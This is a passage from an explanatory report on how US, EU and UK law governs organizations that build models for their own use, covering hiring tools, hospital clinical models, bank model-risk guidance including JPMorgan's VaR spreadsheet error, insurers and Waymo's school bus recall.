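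Colorado's own-use exclusion probably covers the employer in Version B, because it developed the ranking tool itself by fine-tuning a general model it had downloaded. The employer could in theory fall outside the exclusion because the 2026 act counts someone who substantially modifies a tool as a developer, separately from someone who develops one, and the exclusion mentions only a person who "develops and uses" it. Even if the exclusion didn't apply, a developer's main duty is to inform deployers, and the only deployer here is the employer.

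The publisher of the open-weight model is unlikely to be a developer either. The act covers a component's maker only if it intended or marketed the component for use in such tools, and it excludes makers who had no actual knowledge that someone had built their component into one. So in version B nobody has a developer's duties, and what the employer can tell applicants about the underlying model depends on what the publisher chose to release.

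An employer can also lose the exclusion without selling anything. If it hires an outside recruitment agency to fill some of its vacancies and lets the agency run the ranking model, it has arguably made the tool available to another person for consequential decisions. That would make the employer a developer that owes the agency documentation. If the employer gave the same model to a subsidiary with thousands of vacancies of its own, it would probably still be an own-use builder.

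## Hospitals that build their own clinical models

Colorado exempts employers from a developer's duties if they build a hiring tool and keep it in-house. US medical device law has long had a similar exclusion for licensed practitioners, such as a doctor who makes a device for her own patients, but hospitals aren't listed. A hospital whose data team builds a prediction model for several hundred doctors therefore can't be sure whether it has a vendor's duties towards the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. EU law settles the question directly, on terms fairly generous to hospitals.

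### What counts as a device

Under US law, a product, including software, is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, whether or not it is sold. A company that makes such software generally has to register with the FDA, list the product and run a quality system. It also needs FDA clearance or approval before selling riskier products.

In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four criteria that software must meet to qualify:

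- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses, single laboratory results and published guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on the software.

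Machine-learning models often have difficulty meeting the last criterion. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The tool is a device because doctors cannot see which inputs it uses, whether its makers tested it on separate data, or which variables led to a suggestion. A hospital could give its doctors all of this information about its own model, probably more easily than a vendor could, since it has no trade secrets to protect from its staff.

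The FDA treats software that supports urgent decisions as a medical device, however well the software explains its advice. It reasons that a doctor who must act at once has no time to check the software's reasoning, and that people are more likely to over-rely on automated advice under time pressure. Software that searches patient records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device, as is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours.

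The FDA is more lenient with software that predicts longer-term risks. It does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, provided the software meets the other criteria. The same applies to a score that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant.

This leniency is new. The FDA's 2022 guidance treated a risk score for a specific disease as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the 2022 guidance added conditions with no basis in the statute. The FDA replaced it on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez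 and Newberger, 2026) describes as unusual for changes of this size. The new guidance is not binding, and a future FDA could tighten it again just as quickly.

### A doctor's own app and a hospital's own model

None of the four criteria depends on who built the software. The FDA addresses that in a separate document, *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), which describes people the agency does not regard as manufacturers and who therefore need not register, list their products or apply for review. They include licensed practitioners who make or alter software solely for their own practice and do not promote it to others.

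In the FDA's example, Dr. XYZ writes an app that records a patient's heart signals through a smartphone. Dr. XYZ can give the app to patients and let other doctors in the same group practice do the same, even if the practice is a telehealth network. Dr. XYZ becomes a manufacturer only by promoting the app for general use by other doctors.

It is unclear how far this exemption extends to hospitals, which are not licensed practitioners and whose models often come from data scientists who aren't either. *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, a 2023 analysis on the law firm Epstein Becker Green's Health Law Advisor blog, concludes that doctors who program their own tools should be safe from FDA regulation but that hospitals that hire engineers to do it probably are not. The exemption leaves doctors to state medical boards, which can discipline them but are not set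 up to review software written by engineers. Some states also bar hospitals from employing doctors, so a hospital there can hardly call its software part of its own medical practice.

The FDA has also treated hospitals as manufacturers before. When hospitals began cleaning and reusing single-use devices to save money, the FDA claimed authority over the practice, and Congress confirmed it in 2002. In a 2011 rule on software that stores and transfers data from medical devices, the FDA stated that a hospital becomes a manufacturer if it develops such software itself or modifies a purchased product beyond the maker's specifications. If that reasoning applies to clinical models, a hospital remains a customer when its sepsis tool is fine-tuned as the vendor intended, but becomes a manufacturer if its data team retrains the tool using its own method.

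Hospitals have an argument against carrying vendors' duties. In Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis, Stroke*, Thompson, a lawyer at the firm, notes that the FDA's 2022 guidance did not address risk scores that hospitals build and use internally, and that the agency has long made allowance for the practice of medicine. The 2026 guidance also leaves open how to treat these scores.

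| Tool | Sold by a vendor | Written by a doctor for her own practice | Built by a hospital's data team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alarm | Device, with a manufacturer's duties | The doctor is not a manufacturer | Probably a device with the hospital as its manufacturer, but unsettled |
| One-year risk score after a lung transplant | The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | The same | The same |
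| Ranked list of arthritis treatments, with its basis shown | Not a device | Not a device | Not a device |

The uncertainty matters most for urgent tools, where a mistake can kill a patient within hours. A cautious hospital could ask the FDA. But according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, many hospitals do not realise that their own software can become a regulated product, and the FDA has no obvious way to find a model that nobody has registered or advertised.

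### The fight over laboratory-developed tests

The closest legal precedent concerns laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs, makes and uses itself. The laboratory sells results to doctors and patients but never supplies the test, much as a hospital charges for care without supplying its model to others.

After Congress created the modern device rules in 1976, the FDA mostly left laboratory-developed tests alone. According to Papagiannopoulos in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, early versions were usually manual, low-volume tests that a single hospital laboratory used for its own patients. Central laboratories later marketed complex genetic tests across the country.

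In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule that would have treated laboratory-developed tests as devices. Over four years it would have phased in reporting and registration, then labelling, and finally review before use. The FDA expected the rule to affect about 79,000 existing tests at nearly 1,200 laboratories, and 10,000 new tests a year. It planned to apply the rule less strictly to existing tests, tests approved by New York State, and tests that a health system makes for its own patients' unmet needs.

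The FDA argued that a wrong result can lead to a missed diagnosis or the wrong treatment, and that this risk does not depend on whether a laboratory or a factory made the test. The consumer group CSPI agreed, arguing in *Laboratory-Developed Tests Final Rule* (2024) that the rule's public health benefits outweighed its costs. The blood-bank association AABB joined a coalition that opposed the rule. AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) summarises the objections as financial burdens on laboratories, less innovation and worse patient care. Laboratories had some history to support their case, since they developed early tests for the BRCA mutations that raise the risk of breast cancer.

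The FDA's own central estimates moved a great deal. The table gives yearly averages over 20 years, at a 7% discount rate:

| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule (2023) | $31.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Final rule (2024) | $3.5 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Reversal (2025, in 2024 dollars) | $3.7 billion forgone | $1.4 billion saved |

The estimated benefits fell by almost 90% between the proposed and final rules, presumably in part because the FDA had decided to leave most existing tests alone. FDA's *Laboratory Developed Tests Regulatory Impact Analysis (Final Rule)* (2024) still gives wide ranges, with benefits of $1 billion to $11.1 billion a year and costs of $0.6 billion to $3.6 billion. These ranges overlap, so the rule's costs might have exceeded its benefits. The FDA also expected laboratories to spend more than $1 billion a year on compliance, an average of about $850,000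 or more each.

On 31 March 2025 a federal district court in Texas struck down the FDA's rule. Judge Sean Jordan held that a laboratory test is not a device, because it is a professional service rather than a physical product. He reasoned that a radiologist who reads an X-ray uses a device but does not make one. Congress had also given laboratories their own regulator. A 1988 law requires them to be certified, undergo regular inspections and pass proficiency tests several times a year. The FDA argued that this law covers how well a laboratory performs a test, while device law covers whether the test's design is sound. The court rejected that argument and found it implausible that laboratories had been breaking device law for nearly 50 years, protected only by the FDA's decision not to enforce it.

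The FDA did not appeal, and removed the rule from its regulations that September. In the central estimate of the FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the benefits lost by removing the rule exceed the savings by about $2.3 billion a year. The document adds that the savings could instead exceed the lost benefits, and that the figures leave out any effect on innovation. According to Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*, the FDA's leniency still covers only tests that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. A laboratory that supplies its test to others needs clearance or approval like any other vendor.

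A hospital could use the court's reasoning to argue that its sepsis model is part of the care it provides, but the argument is weaker for software. Congress removed some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016, which implies that other software falls within it. The court could also point to the 1988 law as a substitute for FDA oversight, whereas no comparable federal programme inspects the models that hospitals write.

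### Europe's conditions for in-house devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software too, and its Article 5(5) lets health institutions make devices for their own use without most of the duties of a commercial manufacturer. A hospital that builds a sepsis model needs no CE marking and, unlike the makers of most commercial devices of this kind, no assessment by a notified body. In return it must meet these conditions:

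- The device meets the regulation's general safety and performance requirements.
- The hospital makes and uses it under an appropriate quality management system.
- The hospital does not transfer it to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- The hospital justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs, or meets them well enough.
- It documents the device's purpose, design and performance in enough detail for an authority to check its safety.
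- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and explains any safety requirement the device does not fully meet.
- It reviews experience from clinical use and corrects problems.
- It gives the authority information about the device on request.

The hospital must therefore still do most of the work required of a vendor, but no outside body reviews it. The public declaration compensates a little for the missing review by telling patients and researchers that the model exists. The FDA's exemption for doctors requires no similar declaration.

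The condition about equivalent devices is the most restrictive. It steers hospitals towards products that an outside body has assessed, which is sensible if those products work. But the original version of the purchased sepsis tool performed very differently across US hospitals, and a hospital whose model does better than an assessed product on its own patients should be able to justify keeping it. The hospital would need to compare the two locally to show this, so the condition also encourages testing.

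The European Commission proposed looser conditions for in-house devices on 16 December 2025. The device rules had caused unnecessary costs and delayed patients' access to devices, according to an earlier evaluation described by Amand-Eeckhout (2026) for the European Parliament's research service. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the proposal would let hospitals transfer in-house devices to legally independent institutions when this serves public health, and would reduce the information hospitals must give the authorities.

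Lawyers differ on whether the condition about equivalent devices would be removed. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* reports that it would be, while Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* mentions its removal only for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood.

Letting hospitals transfer models to each other would be the larger change for AI. A hospital that receives another's sepsis model is in much the same position as a buyer. It did not train the model, its patients may differ from those of the hospital that built it, and no outside body has assessed the model. A fault could also spread from one hospital to many. Requiring each receiving hospital to test the model on its own patients first would address much of this risk.

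### Why a hospital's device can escape the AI Act

The AI Act generally gives organizations that build AI for their own use almost the same duties as vendors, but in-house medical devices are an exception. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission treats a compulsory outside assessment as the "decisive factor" in whether the AI is high-risk. Devices made in-house under Article 5(5) of the EU's medical device regulations don't need one, so MDCG (2025), guidance from the EU's coordination group of national device regulators, lists them as not high-risk under this test.

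Commercial devices in class IIa or above, a group that includes most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, count as high-risk. A sepsis model would therefore be high-risk if a vendor sold it to the hospital, but not if the hospital built it.

This reading could still be challenged. Under the Commission's draft, manufacturers cannot change a product's risk class by choosing an assessment procedure that avoids an outside body, and a hospital that builds its own device is arguably making such a choice. But unlike the coordination group's table, the draft does not discuss in-house devices.

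An in-house system can still be high-risk because of its use. The Act's list of sensitive uses includes emergency patient triage, so a hospital that builds its own software for this will have a provider's duties from December 2027. Many other clinical prediction models, including most for sepsis, are not on the list.

Medical Device Network reports that the December 2025 proposal would also take medical devices out of the Act's high-risk regime. That would remove the difference in duties between vendors and hospitals by reducing the vendors' duties.

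### How often hospitals test their models

With so little outside assessment, much depends on whether hospitals test models themselves. The best evidence is *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, by Paige Nong, Julia Adler-Milstein and colleagues, published in Health Affairs in January 2025. It uses the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, which 2,425 hospitals answered. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplied their electronic health records.

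Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own health system's data, and only 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals that had developed their own models were more likely to test, as were those with high operating margins and those that belonged to a larger health system.

This counts in favour of own-use builders, but probably less than it seems. The study compares hospitals rather than models. A hospital that can build a model has data scientists who can also test the ones it buys, so the finding may reflect staff and money more than extra care with home-made tools. The hospitals also reported their own testing, and "tested for accuracy" can mean anything from a quick look at past cases to a proper study.

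*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong, Erkin Ötleş and colleagues, was a serious test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model. It compared the model's scores with actual sepsis cases across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays.

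At the alert level studied, Epic's sepsis model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about seven in eight alerts were false. The model missed another 1,709 cases, two-thirds of all sepsis cases. Its ranking score was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported to its customers.

Epic had tested its model, but its test evidently was not enough. The University of Michigan found the problem because it had the records, the statisticians and no stake in the product. A hospital that tests its own model also has records and statisticians, but the people who check the model may be colleagues of those who built it. Publishing the results, as Michigan's researchers did, would help by letting other specialists question the method.

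### The UK's liver-offering score

The best-documented complaint about a medical tool that an organization built for its own use comes from the UK. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation there, has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which patient on the waiting list gets the first offer of a donated liver. It developed the score with its clinical advisers. The score is a conventional statistical model, but a machine-learning model could easily have the same flaw.

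For each patient, the formula estimates two things and subtracts one from the other:

benefit = expected survival over the next five years with the transplant − expected survival over the next five years without it

Suppose a 60-year-old would live 1.5 of the next five years without a liver transplant and 4.3 with one, a benefit of 2.8 years. A 30-year-old would live 3.0 years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, a benefit of 1.7. The older patient gets the liver, even though the younger one might have lived for decades with it, because the formula counts only the first five years.

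Patients, their families and liver specialists noticed that younger people were waiting a long time for a transplant. The Financial Times investigated in November 2023, following a woman in her early thirties who needed a liver. One specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. Attia, Webb and colleagues modelled the effect of age in *Effect of Recipient Age on Prioritisation for Liver Transplantation in the UK* (2024) and found that the scheme disadvantages younger patients. NHS Blood and Transplant has defended the scheme, saying that fewer people now die while waiting.

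That defence may well be correct. A five-year limit is also easier to support with data than a forecast of someone's next 40 years. But a scheme can save lives overall and still leave one group worse off, and outsiders took about five years to make this public. The builder could probably have found the pattern before launch by running the formula on the existing waiting list and comparing the results by age. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed it, because the predictions could all be right. As in the Dutch benefits case, the builder already had the records it needed.

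Outsiders could at least work out what was wrong because NHS Blood and Transplant publishes how it calculates the score, which few hospitals do for their own models.

### The federal rule on model information

The US health department's 2024 rule on certified health-record software, HTI-1, treats supplied clinical models differently from self-built ones. It applies to the companies that make the software. Since January 2025, a company that supplies a predictive model with its records system has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the model, including its purpose, its training data, how the company tested it for accuracy and fairness, and whether anyone has validated it on outside data.

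For a model that the hospital built, the company only has to provide fields for the same information, and nobody has to fill them in. A doctor could therefore look up how Epic tested its sepsis model but find nothing about how her own colleagues tested theirs. She can call those colleagues, which she couldn't do with most vendors' developers, but this gets harder once they have left the hospital.

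In December 2025 the department proposed removing the model-information requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation, known as HTI-5. If the removal takes effect, vendors, like hospitals that build their own models, will not have to fill in the page. Hospitals could still demand the information in their contracts, although a small hospital has little bargaining power with the company that runs its records system. A hospital could record the same information about its own models without anyone's agreement, and the 31 items would be a reasonable template.

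## Banks and their in-house models

Large US banks have kept such records on their own models for years because their supervisors expect it. Banks build models to decide who gets a loan, price investments and estimate how much a portfolio could lose. They also buy models from vendors, and supervisors apply the same principles to both. In April 2026, supervisors replaced their main 2011 guidance with a looser text that covers fewer models and leaves out generative AI.

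### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, wrote *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter. The guidance defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Some inputs can be expert judgement, provided the output is a number. The definition applies regardless of who built the model or whether anyone sold it.

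If the employer with 10,000 applications were a bank, its ranking tool would probably meet this definition in all three versions. The bank would then have these main tasks:

- Inventory: it lists every model in use, under development or recently retired. Each entry covers the model's purpose, inputs, outputs and restrictions, the people responsible, and the dates of past and planned checks.
- Validation: before first use, people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the result, check that it works. If they find serious faults, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight limits.
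- Monitoring: the bank keeps checking the model in use, and at least once a year reviews whether it still works and whether the checks are sufficient.

Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The validators first examine the design and the data, including whether past borrowers resemble the people now applying. They may compare the predictions with those of another model. They also back-test the model by comparing its forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the builders did not use. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 2% chance of default and 5% of them defaulted, the validators look for the cause. The bank should also track how often loan officers overrule the model. If they overrule it often, or their decisions turn out better than the model's when they do, it probably needs rebuilding.

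The supervisors call the underlying principle "effective challenge". Validators need a reason to look for faults, the skill to find them, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

### Models a bank cannot see inside

The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), states that validation "applies equally" to models built in-house and models bought from vendors. If a vendor refuses to show the bank its code, the bank should get test results, known limitations and information about the training data from the vendor, and test the model from outside to make up for what it cannot see.

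A bank can test a bought model with sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time, such as an applicant's income, and checking whether the score moves by a plausible amount. It can also compare the model with a different one, and it should always compare predictions with the results for its own borrowers. If it has adjusted the model to its own business, it should document and justify the changes. It also needs a plan in case the vendor withdraws the product.

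A bank therefore cannot avoid validation by buying a model from a vendor. According to the law firm blog Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, in a discussion of the 2026 text, using a vendor's product "does not outsource model risk". If anything, a model built in-house is easier to validate, because the validators can read the code and question the people who wrote it.

### How this differs from a vendor's duties

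Under the 2011 guidance, a bank's validators must be independent of the people who built the model, though both may work for the same bank. In this respect the guidance is stricter than the EU AI Act, which lets the people who built a hiring system carry out its conformity assessment. The Act also gives banks credit for the governance that financial law already requires of them.

The outside check comes from the supervisor, whose examiners can ask for the inventory, the validation reports and the model itself without a complaint or a suspected breach. None of the other own-use builders discussed so far faces anything similar. The Dutch data protection authority needed a tip to start investigating the benefits agency, and then received wrong answers.

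Banks do not publish their model inventories or validation reports, and examiners' findings are generally confidential. A rejected borrower cannot look up whether anyone validated the model that scored her. Outsiders also can't tell how often validators stop a bad model, so there is little public evidence on how well the arrangement works day to day.

Bank supervision also has a different aim, which is to keep banks solvent. A model can serve that aim even if it leads the bank to treat some customers badly. Like an employer, a lender never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done. US fair lending law covers discrimination separately and entitles rejected applicants to reasons. But a validator who finds that a credit model predicts defaults accurately has done most of what the model guidance requires.

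### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

The best-known failure under this arrangement involved a conventional statistical model and came less than a year after the 2011 guidance. JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had taken a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank measured the risk with value at risk (VaR), here the loss the office was expected not to exceed on 95 of 100 trading days.

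In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office was over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. One of its employees in London was developing a new model that would give a lower figure, and the bank temporarily raised the limit in anticipation, according to the bank's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012). The model was a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data by hand from one to the next. The trader the employee reported to wrote on 23 January that he should "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's Model Review Group, which was independent of the investment office, approved the model at the end of the month. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the office's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million.

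The bank later found that an error in a formula had lowered the figure, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported. To measure how far a rate had moved, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum. For a rate that rose from 100 to 110:

| | Calculation | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| What the modeller intended | 10 ÷ 105 | 9.5% |
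| What the spreadsheet did | 10 ÷ 210 | 4.8% |

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the formula halved every movement it measured. The bank could not establish how much this lowered the total. The new model also differed from the old one in other ways, so the error may not explain the whole fall.

Back-testing should catch an error of this size. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses exceed a correct 95% VaR on about 5 days in 100, and a figure half as large on about 20. Over 40 trading days, that is roughly eight breaches where there should be two. The 2011 guidance uses VaR as its example of a model to back-test, but the reviewers did not test this model properly, according to Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, which quotes the bank's report.

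The position eventually lost about $6 billion. The traders' decisions caused the loss, and a correct model would not have made the position safe, but it would have kept the office's reported risk high while the traders were adding to the position. In May 2012 the bank returned to its old model and nearly doubled the VaR it had published for the office's first quarter.

### Why the reviewers approved it

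The Model Review Group saw some of the operational flaws, including the manual copying, and approved the model anyway. The bank's report, as quoted by Business Insider, found some evidence that the group sped up its review because of the pressure and may have been more willing to overlook flaws. In the terms of the 2011 guidance, the reviewers lacked influence. They were formally independent, but the people waiting for the model were among the bank's most important traders.

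The users had no reason to object either, because the lower figure brought the office back under its limit. The Federal Reserve and OCC had warned that users seldom challenge a result that favours them, and that spreadsheets are especially prone to error.

The case weakens the common argument that own-use builders can be left alone because they suffer from their own mistakes. JPMorgan bore this loss itself, so it had good reason to want an accurate risk figure, but the investment office that built the model wanted a low one. The interests of an employer's recruiters and data team can likewise conflict with the company's, for instance if the team has promised to launch by a certain date.

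Standing access did not help in time either, though it did help afterwards. OCC examiners worked inside the bank, but the Senate subcommittee found that the OCC had failed to investigate repeated breaches of the office's risk limits. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) records that the Federal Reserve and the OCC later imposed consent orders, which are binding agreements to fix specified problems. The bank changed how it governs models, and its board called for more systematic reports on model risk and approvals. A regulator that had to discover a model before inspecting it would have found it harder to bring about these changes.

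### What changed in 2026

Banks spent heavily on validation and documentation under the 2011 guidance. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the industry complained that examiners applied it more rigidly than its authors had intended, especially at small banks. On 17 April 2026 the two supervisors, together with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2:

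| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Any method that turns data into estimates by applying theory | Only complex ones. No simple arithmetic, fixed rules, or generative or agentic AI |
| Harm to manage | Adverse consequences, including to the bank's reputation | Adverse financial consequences |
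| Validation before first use | Expected, with exceptions such as a lack of data | Usual, but an urgent business need can justify earlier use |
| Regular review | At least yearly | Depends on the model |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| A bank that does not follow it | Examiners could criticize it | No criticism for that alone |

The last row probably matters most. Before 2026, an examiner could object simply because a bank had never validated a model. Now the examiner has to connect the missing validation to a danger to the bank. Supervisors can still act if poor model management breaks a law or amounts to an unsafe or unsound practice.

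The new text also relies more on materiality, which combines a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business decisions, measured for example by the size of a loan portfolio. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for, so a model that helps meet a regulatory requirement is more material. If the bank considers a model immaterial, it may only need to list the model and watch for changes.

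That is a sensible way to ration validators' time if the goal is a sound bank, but it works less well for the people a model affects. A ranking of job applicants puts very little of a large bank's money at risk, so the bank could class it as immaterial even though it leads the bank to reject 9,500 people a year without reading their applications. The bank could also class a credit model for a small loan programme as immaterial. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, which had an appendix on safety and compliance issues.

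JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model, since it applied statistical theory to a large portfolio. But the new text excludes "simple arithmetic calculations, such as those found within spreadsheets", and the faulty step was a subtraction and a division. A bank that validated the theory without checking the spreadsheets would repeat the mistake.

### Generative and agentic AI

The 2026 text excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other kinds of AI, so it still applies to a conventional machine-learning model that a bank trains to predict defaults, but not to a language model that reads loan files and writes recommendations. It is unclear whether the guidance covers a language model that the bank has fine-tuned only to produce a score, as the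 employer might in version B.

This exclusion applies equally to bought and home-made systems, but banks should still use their general risk management to decide what controls the excluded tools need. The American Banker commentary *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the technology changes too fast for a fixed framework and that existing expectations and other regulations still apply. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also in American Banker, stresses that bankers must work out for themselves how to handle agentic AI. Both points are valid but incomplete, because in practice banks have the least guidance for the tools they understand least. The OCC's April bulletin on the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including the excluded kinds.

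### Insurers

US insurance supervisors also cover both self-built and bought AI, but they focus more on customers. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. The bulletin applies only in states that issue it, which about half had done by 2025. Under it, insurers should have a written programme to manage the risk of unlawful outcomes for consumers, such as unfair discrimination in prices or claims. For bought systems, the insurer should vet the vendor and seek contract terms that allow audits and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. The regulator can request documents on either kind of system when it examines the insurer.

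### Without a supervisor

An ordinary employer could copy much of what banks do. It could list its models, have someone outside the data team test each one before use, and give that person the power to stop a launch. This would catch honest mistakes, which are probably the most common kind. A second person who recalculated a few rows of JPMorgan's spreadsheet by hand would have found the error without a regulator's involvement.

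An employer's internal validation would be much less effective where managers want the model to pass. A bank's validator who meets resistance can point out that examiners may read the file, but an employer's validator can only appeal to the same managers, and nobody outside will learn if they overrule her.

Some organizations are also too small to have an independent validator. The 2011 guidance let banks hire outside validators if someone at the bank could understand and assess their work. The same arrangement would suit a hospital with a few data scientists, though an outside firm that wants its contract renewed has an incentive to approve the hospital's models.

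If no examiner has standing access, outsiders need some other way to see the validator's findings. Banks can keep these findings confidential because an examiner may read them. An employer that no examiner visits has a weaker case for secrecy, particularly from the applicants its model rejects.

Banks may soon provide better evidence on how much model validation depends on supervisors. They still have the validators and procedures they built under the 2011 guidance, but examiners can no longer criticize them merely for cutting back. If large banks keep validating models as thoroughly as before, their own interest is probably enough to sustain the practice. If they validate less, employers and hospitals that have never faced an examiner are unlikely to do better voluntarily.

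## Robotaxi companies that never sell the car

Waymo, a sister company of Google, develops driving software and runs it in its own fleet of robotaxis. It is an own-use builder because it sells rides but doesn't sell the cars or the software. It still has to report safety defects and recall its vehicles as a carmaker does. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, enforces these duties but, unlike bank supervisors, doesn't keep examiners inside the company.

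### Why recall law does not need a sale

The U.S. Code's *Title 49* defines a manufacturer as a person "manufacturing or assembling motor vehicles or motor vehicle equipment". Resale is part of the definition only for importers. Equipment includes any system or part of a vehicle as originally made, and any similar part made or sold to replace or improve one. A company that builds a driving system and fits it to its own cars is therefore a manufacturer even before it has customers.

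NHTSA (2016) said in an enforcement bulletin that it regards software, including updates, as motor vehicle equipment. It can seek a recall of a self-driving system even if no federal standard covers that technology. The bulletin is not binding, and it describes technology "offered to the public", so a robotaxi company could try to argue that the bulletin doesn't cover software the company keeps for itself. Waymo evidently accepts NHTSA's reading, because its recall reports name Waymo as the manufacturer and its driving system as the recalled equipment.

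A defect can exist before anyone is hurt. According to the bulletin, which draws on court decisions, NHTSA can infer a defect from more than a trivial number of failures without knowing their cause. If it knows the cause, it can find a software defect even before the first failure. The defect must also pose an unreasonable risk to safety, but if the hazard is serious, very few expected injuries can be enough.

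A separate rule in *Title 49* prohibits selling vehicles that do not meet federal safety standards or introducing them into interstate commerce, so the duty can begin with use on the road. NHTSA's *Interpretation ID*, a 2022 legal letter, concerns a company that planned to run non-compliant automated vehicles as "a single captive fleet" and never sell them to ordinary consumers. NHTSA treated commercial use of that fleet, like a sale, as requiring an exemption.

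Since 2015, a manufacturer has been allowed to put a non-compliant vehicle on public roads solely to test or evaluate it, if it agrees not to sell the vehicle afterwards. This exception covers only companies that had made and distributed compliant vehicles in the United States before 4 December 2015, which favours established carmakers over newcomers. A company that adds its software to ordinary cars doesn't need the exception as long as the cars still meet the standards. Companies that use the exception must still report safety defects, a duty that comes from a different section of the law.

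### The school bus recall, step by step

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but drove on too early. Waymo had designed its software to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus and moved the car off.

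Waymo's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives most of the dates:

- 20 August 2025: Waymo releases the update, which reaches much of the fleet by mid-September.
- 22 September: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then proceeds before the bus has retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring finds the event, which the company later identifies as the first known case.
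- October: Waymo's engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause. NHTSA opens an inquiry after a media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus near children who were getting off.
- 30 October: a Waymo safety committee approves an urgent fix outside the normal release schedule.
- 5 to 17 November: Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars.
- 2 December: Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall, after also looking at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.
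- 10 December: Waymo submits the report, which covers 3,067 vehicles. It lists 12 citations and no collisions.

On 3 December, NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo had to identify every vehicle and report the number of encounters with stopped school buses. It also had to hand over complaints, citations, test results and video of each incident, and explain why the software had acted as it did. A company that refuses can face a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

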